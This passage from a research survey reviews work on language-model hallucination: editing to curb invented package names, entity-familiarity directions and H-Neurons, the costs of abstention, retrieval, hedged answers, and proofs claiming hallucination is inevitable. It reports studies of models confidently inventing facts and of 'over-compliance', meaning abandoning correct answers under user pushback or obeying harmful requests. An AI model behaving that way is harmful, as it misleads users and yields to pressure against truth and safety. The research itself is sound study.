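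Liu and colleagues tested BOUND with individual parts removed, which gives some idea of why it works. On a sample of unused questions, the complete version produced an average invented share of 15.1%. Without L(invented), the share rose to 56.5%, higher than in the unedited models. Without L(real), the models hardly recommended real packages at all. With the five matrices picked at random, the share was 21.5%, so choosing where to edit helped in this case. By contrast, causal tracing gave Hase and colleagues almost no guidance for editing single facts.

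The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The share of invented packages fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote complete programs, where invented packages are at least as dangerous as in a list. Scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming ability, mostly changed by less than two percentage points.

A package also counts as "real" if it merely exists, so a model that answered every question with the same popular package would get a perfect score. This extreme is unlikely because BOUND learns from real packages that the model had suggested for the question, but Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the recommendations suited the task. Some invented names may also recur across questions, so part of the gain on questions not used in training may come from suppressing names already seen in training.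 About 31% of the answers to those questions still contained at least one invented package.

BOUND could learn from the model's own mistakes because a public index shows which packages exist. A program could check each recommended package against the same index before installing it, and would catch every unregistered name. It would not catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered, so making the model less likely to invent names is still useful.

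## Reducing the tendency to guess

BOUND relied on a public package index, but most questions have no equivalent. A more general remedy would change what the model does whenever it is about to guess. The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. A model that lacks the fact should abstain or look it up, but if the model has the fact and fails to use it, abstaining loses an answer it could have given.

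### Missing facts and unused facts

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found errors of the second kind in every model and dataset it examined. Different models also failed on different questions, so the paper recommends training an error detector on examples from the model it will monitor.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two causes. Each of its 2,925 questions names two scientists with similar careers and gives a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. To illustrate, the researchers describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. The model has to choose one name without searching the web. The researchers also ask about the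 deciding fact for each scientist in separate questions, called probes. A model that answers both probes correctly but chooses the wrong name had the information and did not apply it.

| Model and reasoning setting | Error rate | Errors with both probes right | Errors with both probes wrong | Error rate with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
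| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 3.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

The third and fourth columns give shares of each model's errors. In the remaining errors, the model got exactly one probe wrong. Complete ignorance of the deciding facts therefore explains very few of these mistakes.

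These shares do not apply to hallucinations in general. The models answered both probes correctly on 60% to 98% of all questions, so many of their errors were bound to fall in that group. Knowledge still mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting chose wrongly in 19% of the cases where it got both probes right and in 40% of the others. The test also offers two real names and no way to abstain, so it measures how well a model chooses between candidates rather than how readily it invents an answer. Hu and colleagues exclude from their conclusions both failures to abstain and answers invented because the model lacks the knowledge.

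Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were frequent in training and can outweigh the deciding fact. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more often the training data contained the wrong association than the right one. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, even though the deciding fact is in the prompt to change it. All eight configurations erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which rules out the simplest version of the theory, that models just prefer famous names. Hu and colleagues suggest that links to particular awards, institutions or fields cause the errors, but they could not inspect the training data to check.

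*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a wider sample of four million responses from 13 models. It classifies each fact by whether a model has encoded it and, if so, whether the model can recall it directly, only after reasoning, or not at all. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many of their errors came from failed recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, and reasoning recovered some of those facts. The high share of encoded facts in one benchmark is little evidence about a private person's birthday, which may never have been in the training data.

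In the test with scientists, more reasoning cut errors by about three quarters for Claude and DeepSeek but hardly helped GPT-5.2 or Gemini. Other studies have found that reasoning increases hallucination and makes models abstain less. Both results can be right, because reasoning can help a model choose between two names it knows but can also help it construct an answer when it should have abstained.

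### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could abstain at the right moments if something inside it indicated which subjects it has facts about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that learn to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

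x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to see what a direction responds to.

The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. One direction was active on known names of all four kinds, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unfamiliar names, such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

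To test whether these directions affect behaviour, they added one of them to the hidden state while the chat version of the model processed the question:

new x = x + αd

They chose a large α, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate of the 2-billion-weight model to almost 100%. Adding the "known" direction instead lowered the rate slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

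Steering has side effects because it makes the model treat every name as unfamiliar, or every name as familiar, without improving its ability to tell them apart. Adding the "unknown" direction also made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues saw this most clearly in the attention components that extract a subject's attributes, which is the third step in Geva and colleagues' account of recall. The intervention therefore appears to obstruct recall as well as prompt a refusal.

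They also made a permanent change to the weights. For every matrix W that writes into the hidden state, they removed the part that writes along the "unknown" direction, here a row vector d of length 1:

new W = W − W dᵀd

Refusals fell sharply. This is a successful edit of a general tendency, but it makes the model guess more.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the computations of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a related arrangement. Claude declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic describes as counter-intuitive. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, "known entity" circuits override this default when they are active, sometimes wrongly. This kind of error could occur when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact.

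Recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether the model can recall a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player as known if the model could supply two facts about him, even if it could not supply his birth date. They therefore also looked for a direction that predicts wrong answers. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, responds to passages such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

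### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for single neurons whose activity accompanies false answers. They put each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, to a model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining. For each neuron they calculated its share of the MLP block's output during the words that carry the answer:

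contribution of neuron j = length of the vector that j adds / length of the block's whole output

A statistical classifier then learned to predict false answers from these contributions. Training penalized the classifier for each neuron it used, which pushed it to rely on very few. The neurons it associated with false answers are the H-Neurons, and they made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model.

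On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, classifiers built on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time in six open models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. The neurons also helped on biomedical questions and usually on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". In Gao and colleagues' table, accuracy on the invented subjects for Llama-3.1-8B was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons, although they describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

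They then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a right answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. All four behaviours became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety. The effect was modest, with rates rising on average by about three percentage points for each unit of the factor in the three smaller models and by about 2.4 in the three larger ones.

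Lower compliance is not always an improvement. In the test with misleading passages, the prompt contains invented information, and the answer key marks replies that follow it as correct, while Gao and colleagues count them as over-compliance. A model that followed passages less would resist planted falsehoods, but it might also ignore a lease the user had pasted in or a correction supplied by a retrieval system. Under the definition of Ji and colleagues, some replies that ignored such text would be new hallucinations. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is insufficient, because a developer must also preserve helpfulness.

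In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using stricter labels (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). The neurons again predicted false answers, very well on biomedical questions (an AUROC of 0.97 in Gemma) but weakly on questions that people had typed into a search engine (0.63). When the researchers switched off the nine neurons they had found with TriviaQA, Gemma's share of right answers to ordinary questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the loss may come from disturbing any neurons at all.

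Cavus and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. It does not show that the model hallucinates less, because their scoring counts refusals as incorrect. The lost correct answers could have become either refusals or errors.

They also doubt that these neurons are special. Using three sets of questions, they found 22 in Gemma. None was selected with all three sets, and 19 were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had not selected. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, such a classifier tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons can then be good for detecting hallucinations while the model goes on using the others. Hochman and colleagues found that facts appear to have similar backups.

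### What it costs to withhold an answer

Signals of this kind are safer to use as a filter, which leaves the model unchanged and replaces a risky answer with "I don't know". Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a filter stops 16 of the 20 errors but also eight of the 80 right answers. The user receives 72 right answers, four errors and 24 abstentions. The share of errors among the answers falls from 20% to 5.3%, and the share of all questions answered correctly falls from 80% to 72%. Because the filter prevents two errors for each right answer it loses, it is worth using if an error does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

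This filter is better than most real ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published detectors and found that their AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. To compare such detectors with the example, assume that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width. If each filter must stop 16 of the 20 errors, the results are:

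| Filter | Right answers | Errors | Abstentions | Error penalty above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 | – |
| AUROC 0.93 (the example) | 72 | 4 | 24 | 0.5 |
| AUROC 0.85 | 59 | 4 | 37 | 1.3 |
| AUROC 0.73 | 41 | 4 | 55 | 2.4 |

Yona and colleagues reach similar figures by simulating a model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% discards 52% of the right answers. The loss falls to about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

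Calibration does not prevent this loss. In the simulation, the model's confidence closely matches how often it is right, but the model is often as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

Some errors are especially hard to filter. Hu and colleagues tried six detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to their questions about scientists. The detectors had no access to evidence about the scientists, and their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.66. Three of them look for disagreement or uncertainty in the model's output, which helps little when the model is confidently wrong.

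### Training a model to abstain

Training can build the filter into the model. The simplest way is to include examples of declining to answer in the supervised finetuning data, as Google did for Gemma 2.

Finetuning a model to say "I don't know" is difficult because the right label depends on the model. Yona and colleagues point out that a finetuning dataset is fixed, while the facts a model can recall vary between models and change during training. Training a model to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered teaches it to claim ignorance falsely, and training it on an answer it doesn't know teaches it to sound confident without grounds. Developers can instead reward abstention during reinforcement learning, so that the reward depends on the answers the model currently gives. They then have to choose a penalty for errors, as in the scoring rules discussed earlier.

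Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess. Their results can be used to estimate how many right answers a model loses by abstaining, which OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini cannot show because those are two different models. Without the instruction, wrong answers fell from 76.7 to 20.8 per 100 questions and right answers fell from 21.8 to 16.0. Abstaining therefore prevented about 73% of the errors and lost about 27% of the right answers. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, within the range that Yona and colleagues found for separate detectors. Because most of the guesses were wrong, the model avoided about 56 errors and lost about six right answers, which improves its score if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.1 of the credit for a right answer.

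On easier questions, the same caution would lose more right answers for each error avoided. If a model could answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and withheld the same proportions of right and wrong answers, it would lose about 24 right answers to avoid seven errors. Developers therefore cannot judge abstention training by testing only hard questions. Yona and colleagues recommend checking whether a model trained to decline obscure questions has also become evasive about familiar ones, or less useful for programming and reasoning. They also want developers to publish the whole curve of errors against right answers lost. A lower hallucination rate by itself may show only that the model declines more often.

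They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge to models, and much less from models getting better at recognizing what they don't know. As evidence, they plot the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the cautious ones gave fewer right answers. No model combined broad coverage with few errors.

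Newer results somewhat weaken the claim that this combination is unachievable. On AA-Omniscience in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon gave an estimated 59 right and five wrong answers per 100 questions. More than nine in ten of its definite answers were therefore right, even though it answered over half the questions on a difficult test. This could be because the model recognizes its limits better or because it has learned more of the facts. To find out which, an evaluator would have to make it guess on the remaining questions and count how many it gets right.

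### Supplying the evidence

Retrieval avoids the choice between guessing and abstaining by giving the model the missing information. In the test with scientists, Hu and colleagues repeated every question with the profiles of both candidates in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting went from 699 errors to five, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. The profiles therefore also prevented most of the errors in which the model knew the facts but failed to use them.

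This is an upper limit for what a search engine could achieve, because the researchers supplied the right two profiles, drawn from the same source as the questions. A real search can return the wrong person or nothing useful. Still, OpenAI reports near-perfect SimpleQA scores for some models, which suggests that search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions.

Evidence also helps after the model has answered. A checker that compared Llama's answers with the profiles of both scientists reached an AUROC of 0.99, while the detectors without evidence reached at most 0.66. With a detector that accurate, a developer could block nearly all errors and lose few correct answers. However, this checker too was given the correct profiles.

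In everyday use, the model or the software around it has to decide when to search. Searching for everything is slow and expensive, but searching only when the model is uncertain misses its confident errors. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents called their tools far more often than necessary. They also warn that a test which scores only the final answer cannot detect this problem, because a model that judges poorly when to search can still answer correctly as long as the search engine returns good results.

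Retrieved text can also be wrong or contradict what the model learned in training. Training a model to rely more on its prompts helps it use a correct document, but also makes it easier to mislead with a false one.

### Answering with stated doubt

Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides answering plainly and abstaining, which is for the model to answer and give its level of confidence. They call this goal faithful uncertainty and treat it as one part of metacognition, the ability to recognize one's own uncertainty and act on it.

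Under this definition, a model is faithful if, for each individual answer, the doubt its wording expresses (linguistic uncertainty) matches how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again (intrinsic uncertainty). A model that names the same birthday in six out of ten attempts and other dates in the rest should present that date as tentative, but it can state the date plainly if it gives it every time. A model that put "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer would fail, because it would also hedge the answers that are stable.

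Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence. Abstaining on all of them prevents 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the user that any of the 100 may be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that hedging is also a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because it only has to reflect the model's own uncertainty, which its weights determine, whereas eliminating errors requires detecting which answers are false.

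The hedged replies still contain 40 false statements, but these no longer count as hallucinations because Yona and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, use the word only for confident errors. Hedging helps a user who can check the answer, such as a historian who looks up a doubtful date, much more than it helps someone who needs a drug dose immediately and has no other source.

A more serious objection is that models make some errors consistently. Gao and colleagues easily collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered wrongly ten times out of ten. If those wrong answers agree with one another, a perfectly faithful model would state them with full confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can correct. But in the results with scientists, models often chose the wrong name after answering both relevant probes correctly,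 which suggests that more knowledge is not always enough. For those errors, Hu and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, comparing the final answer with facts that the model supplies separately, and answering again or abstaining if they conflict.

Yona and colleagues also address the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They argue that doubt need not be intrusive in a long text, where a model can flag one date or one line of code and leave the rest unmarked. They acknowledge that their proposal depends on users being able to interpret such flags, but they do not test whether users would read them correctly.

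Current models usually sound confident even when repeated attempts give different answers. Researchers have tried to correct this with special prompts, finetuning and steering of hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and reports that the approach generalizes across models and tasks.

Testing such methods requires more than checking whether answers are right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) fixes in advance whether the model has the information a question needs, then judges whether the response suits that condition. One type of question, for example, asks for a value missing from a supplied document. A model could still score well by learning to hedge whenever a name is rare, without drawing on its own uncertainty. It would then express doubt about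 obscure facts it recalls reliably, but not about familiar subjects it gets wrong.

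## What the proofs of inevitability show

The methods in the previous section make models hallucinate less often, but none brings the rate to zero. Several mathematical papers claim to prove that no method ever will. They define hallucination differently, and under some of the definitions even "I don't know" is a hallucination. A proof's implications for a deployed chatbot depend on its definition of hallucination and its assumptions about the model and the questions.

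### A truth chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, start from a function f that gives the one correct output for every possible input. Both f and the language model h are computable, which means that a program can work out each output in a finite time. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input s for which

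h(s) ≠ f(s)

The definition doesn't limit the amount of training data or training time, so the result would apply to models far better than today's.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write down the answer of every model to every question in a table. Then choose a truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal. With three models and three questions, the result could look like this:

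| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 8 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **7** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 8 | **I don't know** |
| Truth, f | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Every model now disagrees with the truth at least once. In the real proof, the table is infinite and each training stage of each model has its own row, so more training only moves a model to another row that also contains an error. In a second version of the proof, the true answer to question k differs from the answers in every row up to and including row k. The model in row k is then wrong on question k and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

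Under the formal definition, Model 3 hallucinates even though it gave two right answers and declined the third question, because "I don't know" is not the correct output. But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers "will never hallucinate". That fits the ordinary meaning of the word but not their definition, under which such a model hallucinates on every question where declining is not the correct output.

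The order of the steps matters even more, because the proof chooses the truth, f, only after the models have given their answers. The theorem therefore shows that every model gets some possible truth wrong, but not that it gets the actual truth wrong. If f is fixed first, a program that computes f is a model that never errs. The theorem also applies to a pocket calculator, because some function disagrees with its sums, but that doesn't make the calculator unreliable at addition. OpenAI gives a similar counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does well-formed calculations such as "3+8", and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

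Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This argument works only if there are real questions that a model cannot compute, and they give examples. One is to list every string of length n that can be written with two characters, a task whose correct answer is fixed in advance. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is eight for n = 3 and more than a trillion for n = 40. The running time of current models grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so beyond some length none of them can finish the list.

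A model can still avoid a false answer by replying that the list is too long. Bowen Xu (2025) makes this point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* about problems that have no solution or need too many resources, although Xu also believes that hallucination is inevitable. Xu also objects that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain every correct answer. This is correct but has little practical value, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens already allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

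The theorem gives no error rate for a deployed system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't apply when a model receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. They conclude that no language model should make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the theorem that developers should aim for "robust reduction and effective management" instead of complete elimination. Both recommendations may be sensible, but measured error rates support them better than the theorem does, because the theorem also applies to calculators.

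### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and even strengthen it. They construct a single truth for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. Such a truth cannot itself be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model without errors. They then argue that the number of inputs is the wrong thing to count. What matters to users is the probability of getting a false answer:

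hallucination probability = Pr(h(S) is not in F(S))

Here S is a question drawn at random from those users ask, and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it. Allowing a set also removes the requirement that every question have exactly one correct output.

An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter an error only about once in a million questions (1/2²⁰).

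Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can push the hallucination probability as close to zero as a developer wants, whatever the truth is, under three conditions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There is enough training data.

To calculate in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs to know a limit on how often long questions occur.

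Their proof uses a program that stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to any other question. The proof counts an empty reply as an error unless it happens to be a correct answer, and the program succeeds because it has seen almost everything users ask. If it replied "I don't know" instead, and evaluators accepted that, it would never hallucinate, however little training data it had, as long as that data contained no errors.

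Memorizing every answer takes an impossible amount of data. Suppose questions consist of 26 letters and spaces, and 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters, the length of "Who owns Beats Music". To guarantee an error rate below 1% in at least 99% of training runs, the formula in the proof requires about 10³⁴ examples. This number grows exponentially with question length, and no method can avoid that growth for every possible set of correct answers. Suzuki and colleagues point out that patterns in real language could reduce the amount, but their proof does not use them.

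The result shows that the diagonal argument doesn't explain why a chatbot invents a birthday. The cause lies in the chatbot's data, training or algorithm. But the result does not show that a developer could get enough data, and the first condition fails whenever users ask about events after the training data ends. Whether a small probability is negligible also depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues appeal to information theory, which ignores errors of arbitrarily small probability, but a chatbot that errs once in a million answers would still give a thousand false answers in every billion.

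### From recognizing valid answers to producing them

Neither of these results explains why a model invents a birthday when it could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues address this question in work that grew out of an earlier theorem by two of them. They define hallucination in the ordinary way, as a plausible false statement, and count "I don't know" as a valid response.

Their argument compares producing a valid answer with recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are false responses chosen at random. A classifier has to label each item valid or false. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If |E| is the number of possible false responses, the researchers label an item valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. They prove that

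err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a false response.
- err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong in the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| is the number of valid responses.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total probability that those responses have in the training text.

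Take one person whose birthday is missing from the training data, and leave abstention aside for a moment. There is one valid date and there are 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a classifier it labels everything false. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the valid half, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No response is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives

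err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 0.9973

The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 0.9973.

The proof deals with the responses above and below the threshold separately. A false response above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model but makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Such responses therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid responses. A calibrated model gives all the responses below the threshold the same total probability that these valid ones have in the training text. There are at most |V| valid responses and the model gives each of these at most 1/|E|, so they account for only a little of that total, and the rest must go to false responses.

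This argument does not depend on transformers, on producing text one token at a time, or on errors in the training text. The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only when the classification problem is hard and δ is small.

### The singleton rate

A real model has seen some birthdays many times and others never. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. They count the people who appear in exactly one training example, ignoring examples that abstain, and divide by the total number of examples, including abstentions. The result, called the singleton rate, is close to the probability that the next example will be about someone new.

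To see why, suppose each example concerns a certain person with a small probability q. The probability that she is absent from N examples and then appears in the next one is q(1 − q)ᴺ. The probability that she appears exactly once in N examples is Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, and dividing by N gives her average contribution to the singleton rate, q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. Because q is small, this is almost equal to the first probability.

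The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern helps to predict it. It also assumes a single way of writing each answer, error-free training data, and test questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. In the form that OpenAI's preprint gives, at least 99% of the time

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

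where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration, the guarantee depends heavily on the number of training examples:

| Training examples, N | 2/364 | Sample term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | None |

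The theorem's lower bound is weaker with fewer examples because the singleton rate is then a less certain estimate of what is missing, not because models trained on less data hallucinate less. A second part of the theorem shows that, for 100 million examples, some calibrated training method has an error rate of at most 20.1%. The lowest error rate that a calibrated method can achieve is therefore between about 18% and 20%, close to the singleton rate.

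Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary does not distinguish facts from examples. If 100 examples mention 20 people once each and ten people eight times each, the singleton rate is 20% of examples, but two thirds of the 30 birthdays appear only once. The error rate in the theorem also weights each question by how often it comes up, so users who ask mainly about celebrities will get fewer false birthdays than the bound suggests, and users who ask about their neighbours will get more.

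The earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), has stricter requirements. It covers text generated without a prompt, does not consider abstention, and assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the average one. Its bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound gives no information at a singleton rate of 0.20. The theorem suits statements with far more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half the posts about such lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

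Kalai and colleagues cite an experimental test of the earlier bound. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving some training examples extra weight. Doing this to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. Both results fit the formula, in which err can fall only if the singleton rate falls or δ rises.

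Those percentages imply a training set of only about 5,200 examples. At that size, the sample term in the newer theorem is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, but the relationship still appeared. This suggests that the effect begins with far less data than the newer proof needs to give a guarantee. Simulations built to resemble the theorem's assumptions are weaker evidence about a commercial chatbot.

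The singleton rate also does not explain some hallucinations. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other reference lists, but invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents these titles poorly, so it is less reliable than a database built from the same text.

They illustrate this kind of error with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for both. If it chooses "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first prompt and 70% on the second. The average error rate is 50% whatever probabilities it assigns. More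 training data would not help, but a model that reads the whole sentence would. The same result sets no minimum error rate if the model may abstain.

### Why the bound applies to calibrated models

Under the formula, the only way to eliminate errors without more data is to let δ rise, but pretraining pushes δ down. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, changing s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. A training process that can make this adjustment will therefore continue until δ is close to zero.

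Later training has other goals and often worsens calibration. Kalai and Vempala reprint measurements showing this for GPT-4, as does the OpenAI preprint. A section of the preprint is titled "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

A post-trained model can avoid errors without violating the bound, for example by always answering "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives the correct birthday. This model puts all of its probability on a response that never occurs in that text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the formula is then negative, which is consistent with the model's error rate of zero.

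Such a model is useless, but a more helpful one can avoid the theorem's bound in the same way. It could give the right date for everyone in the training data and decline to answer for everyone else, who account for 20% of the questions. It would make no false statements and answer 80% of the questions. Its δ would be 0.2, because it abstains on the other 20%, where the training text would have given a date. That is just enough to cancel a singleton rate of 0.20. The theorem doesn't prevent a developer from building this model, but doing so is difficult in practice because the model would have to recognize which birthdays it can recall, and the detectors in the previous section do this imperfectly.

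Including some abstentions in the training text does not prevent hallucination by itself, because a calibrated base model abstains about as often as the text it was trained on. If the training text contains answers to half of its questions about obscure people's birthdays, the model will answer about half of such questions too, including some about people whose birthdays it never saw.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that models after post-training should be "poorly calibrated". They measure calibration by δ, which compares the model's output with its training text. Calibration in the usual sense compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, and lets the model warn users about doubtful answers. A model could correctly estimate that its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and then decline to give it. Its estimate would still be sound even though its output no longer matched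 the training text.

The theorem explains where a deployed chatbot's tendency to guess comes from, but it doesn't give a minimum error rate for the chatbot. Whether the tendency persists depends on later training, including whether the scoring rewards guessing over abstaining.

### Excess confidence and the open world

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses a definition much further from the ordinary one. The paper describes a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with partial information and trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the components report their information truthfully, the answer is no more confident than that information supports, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can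 meet all four conditions when they compete over a fact they all hold. This obstacle does not arise without such competition.

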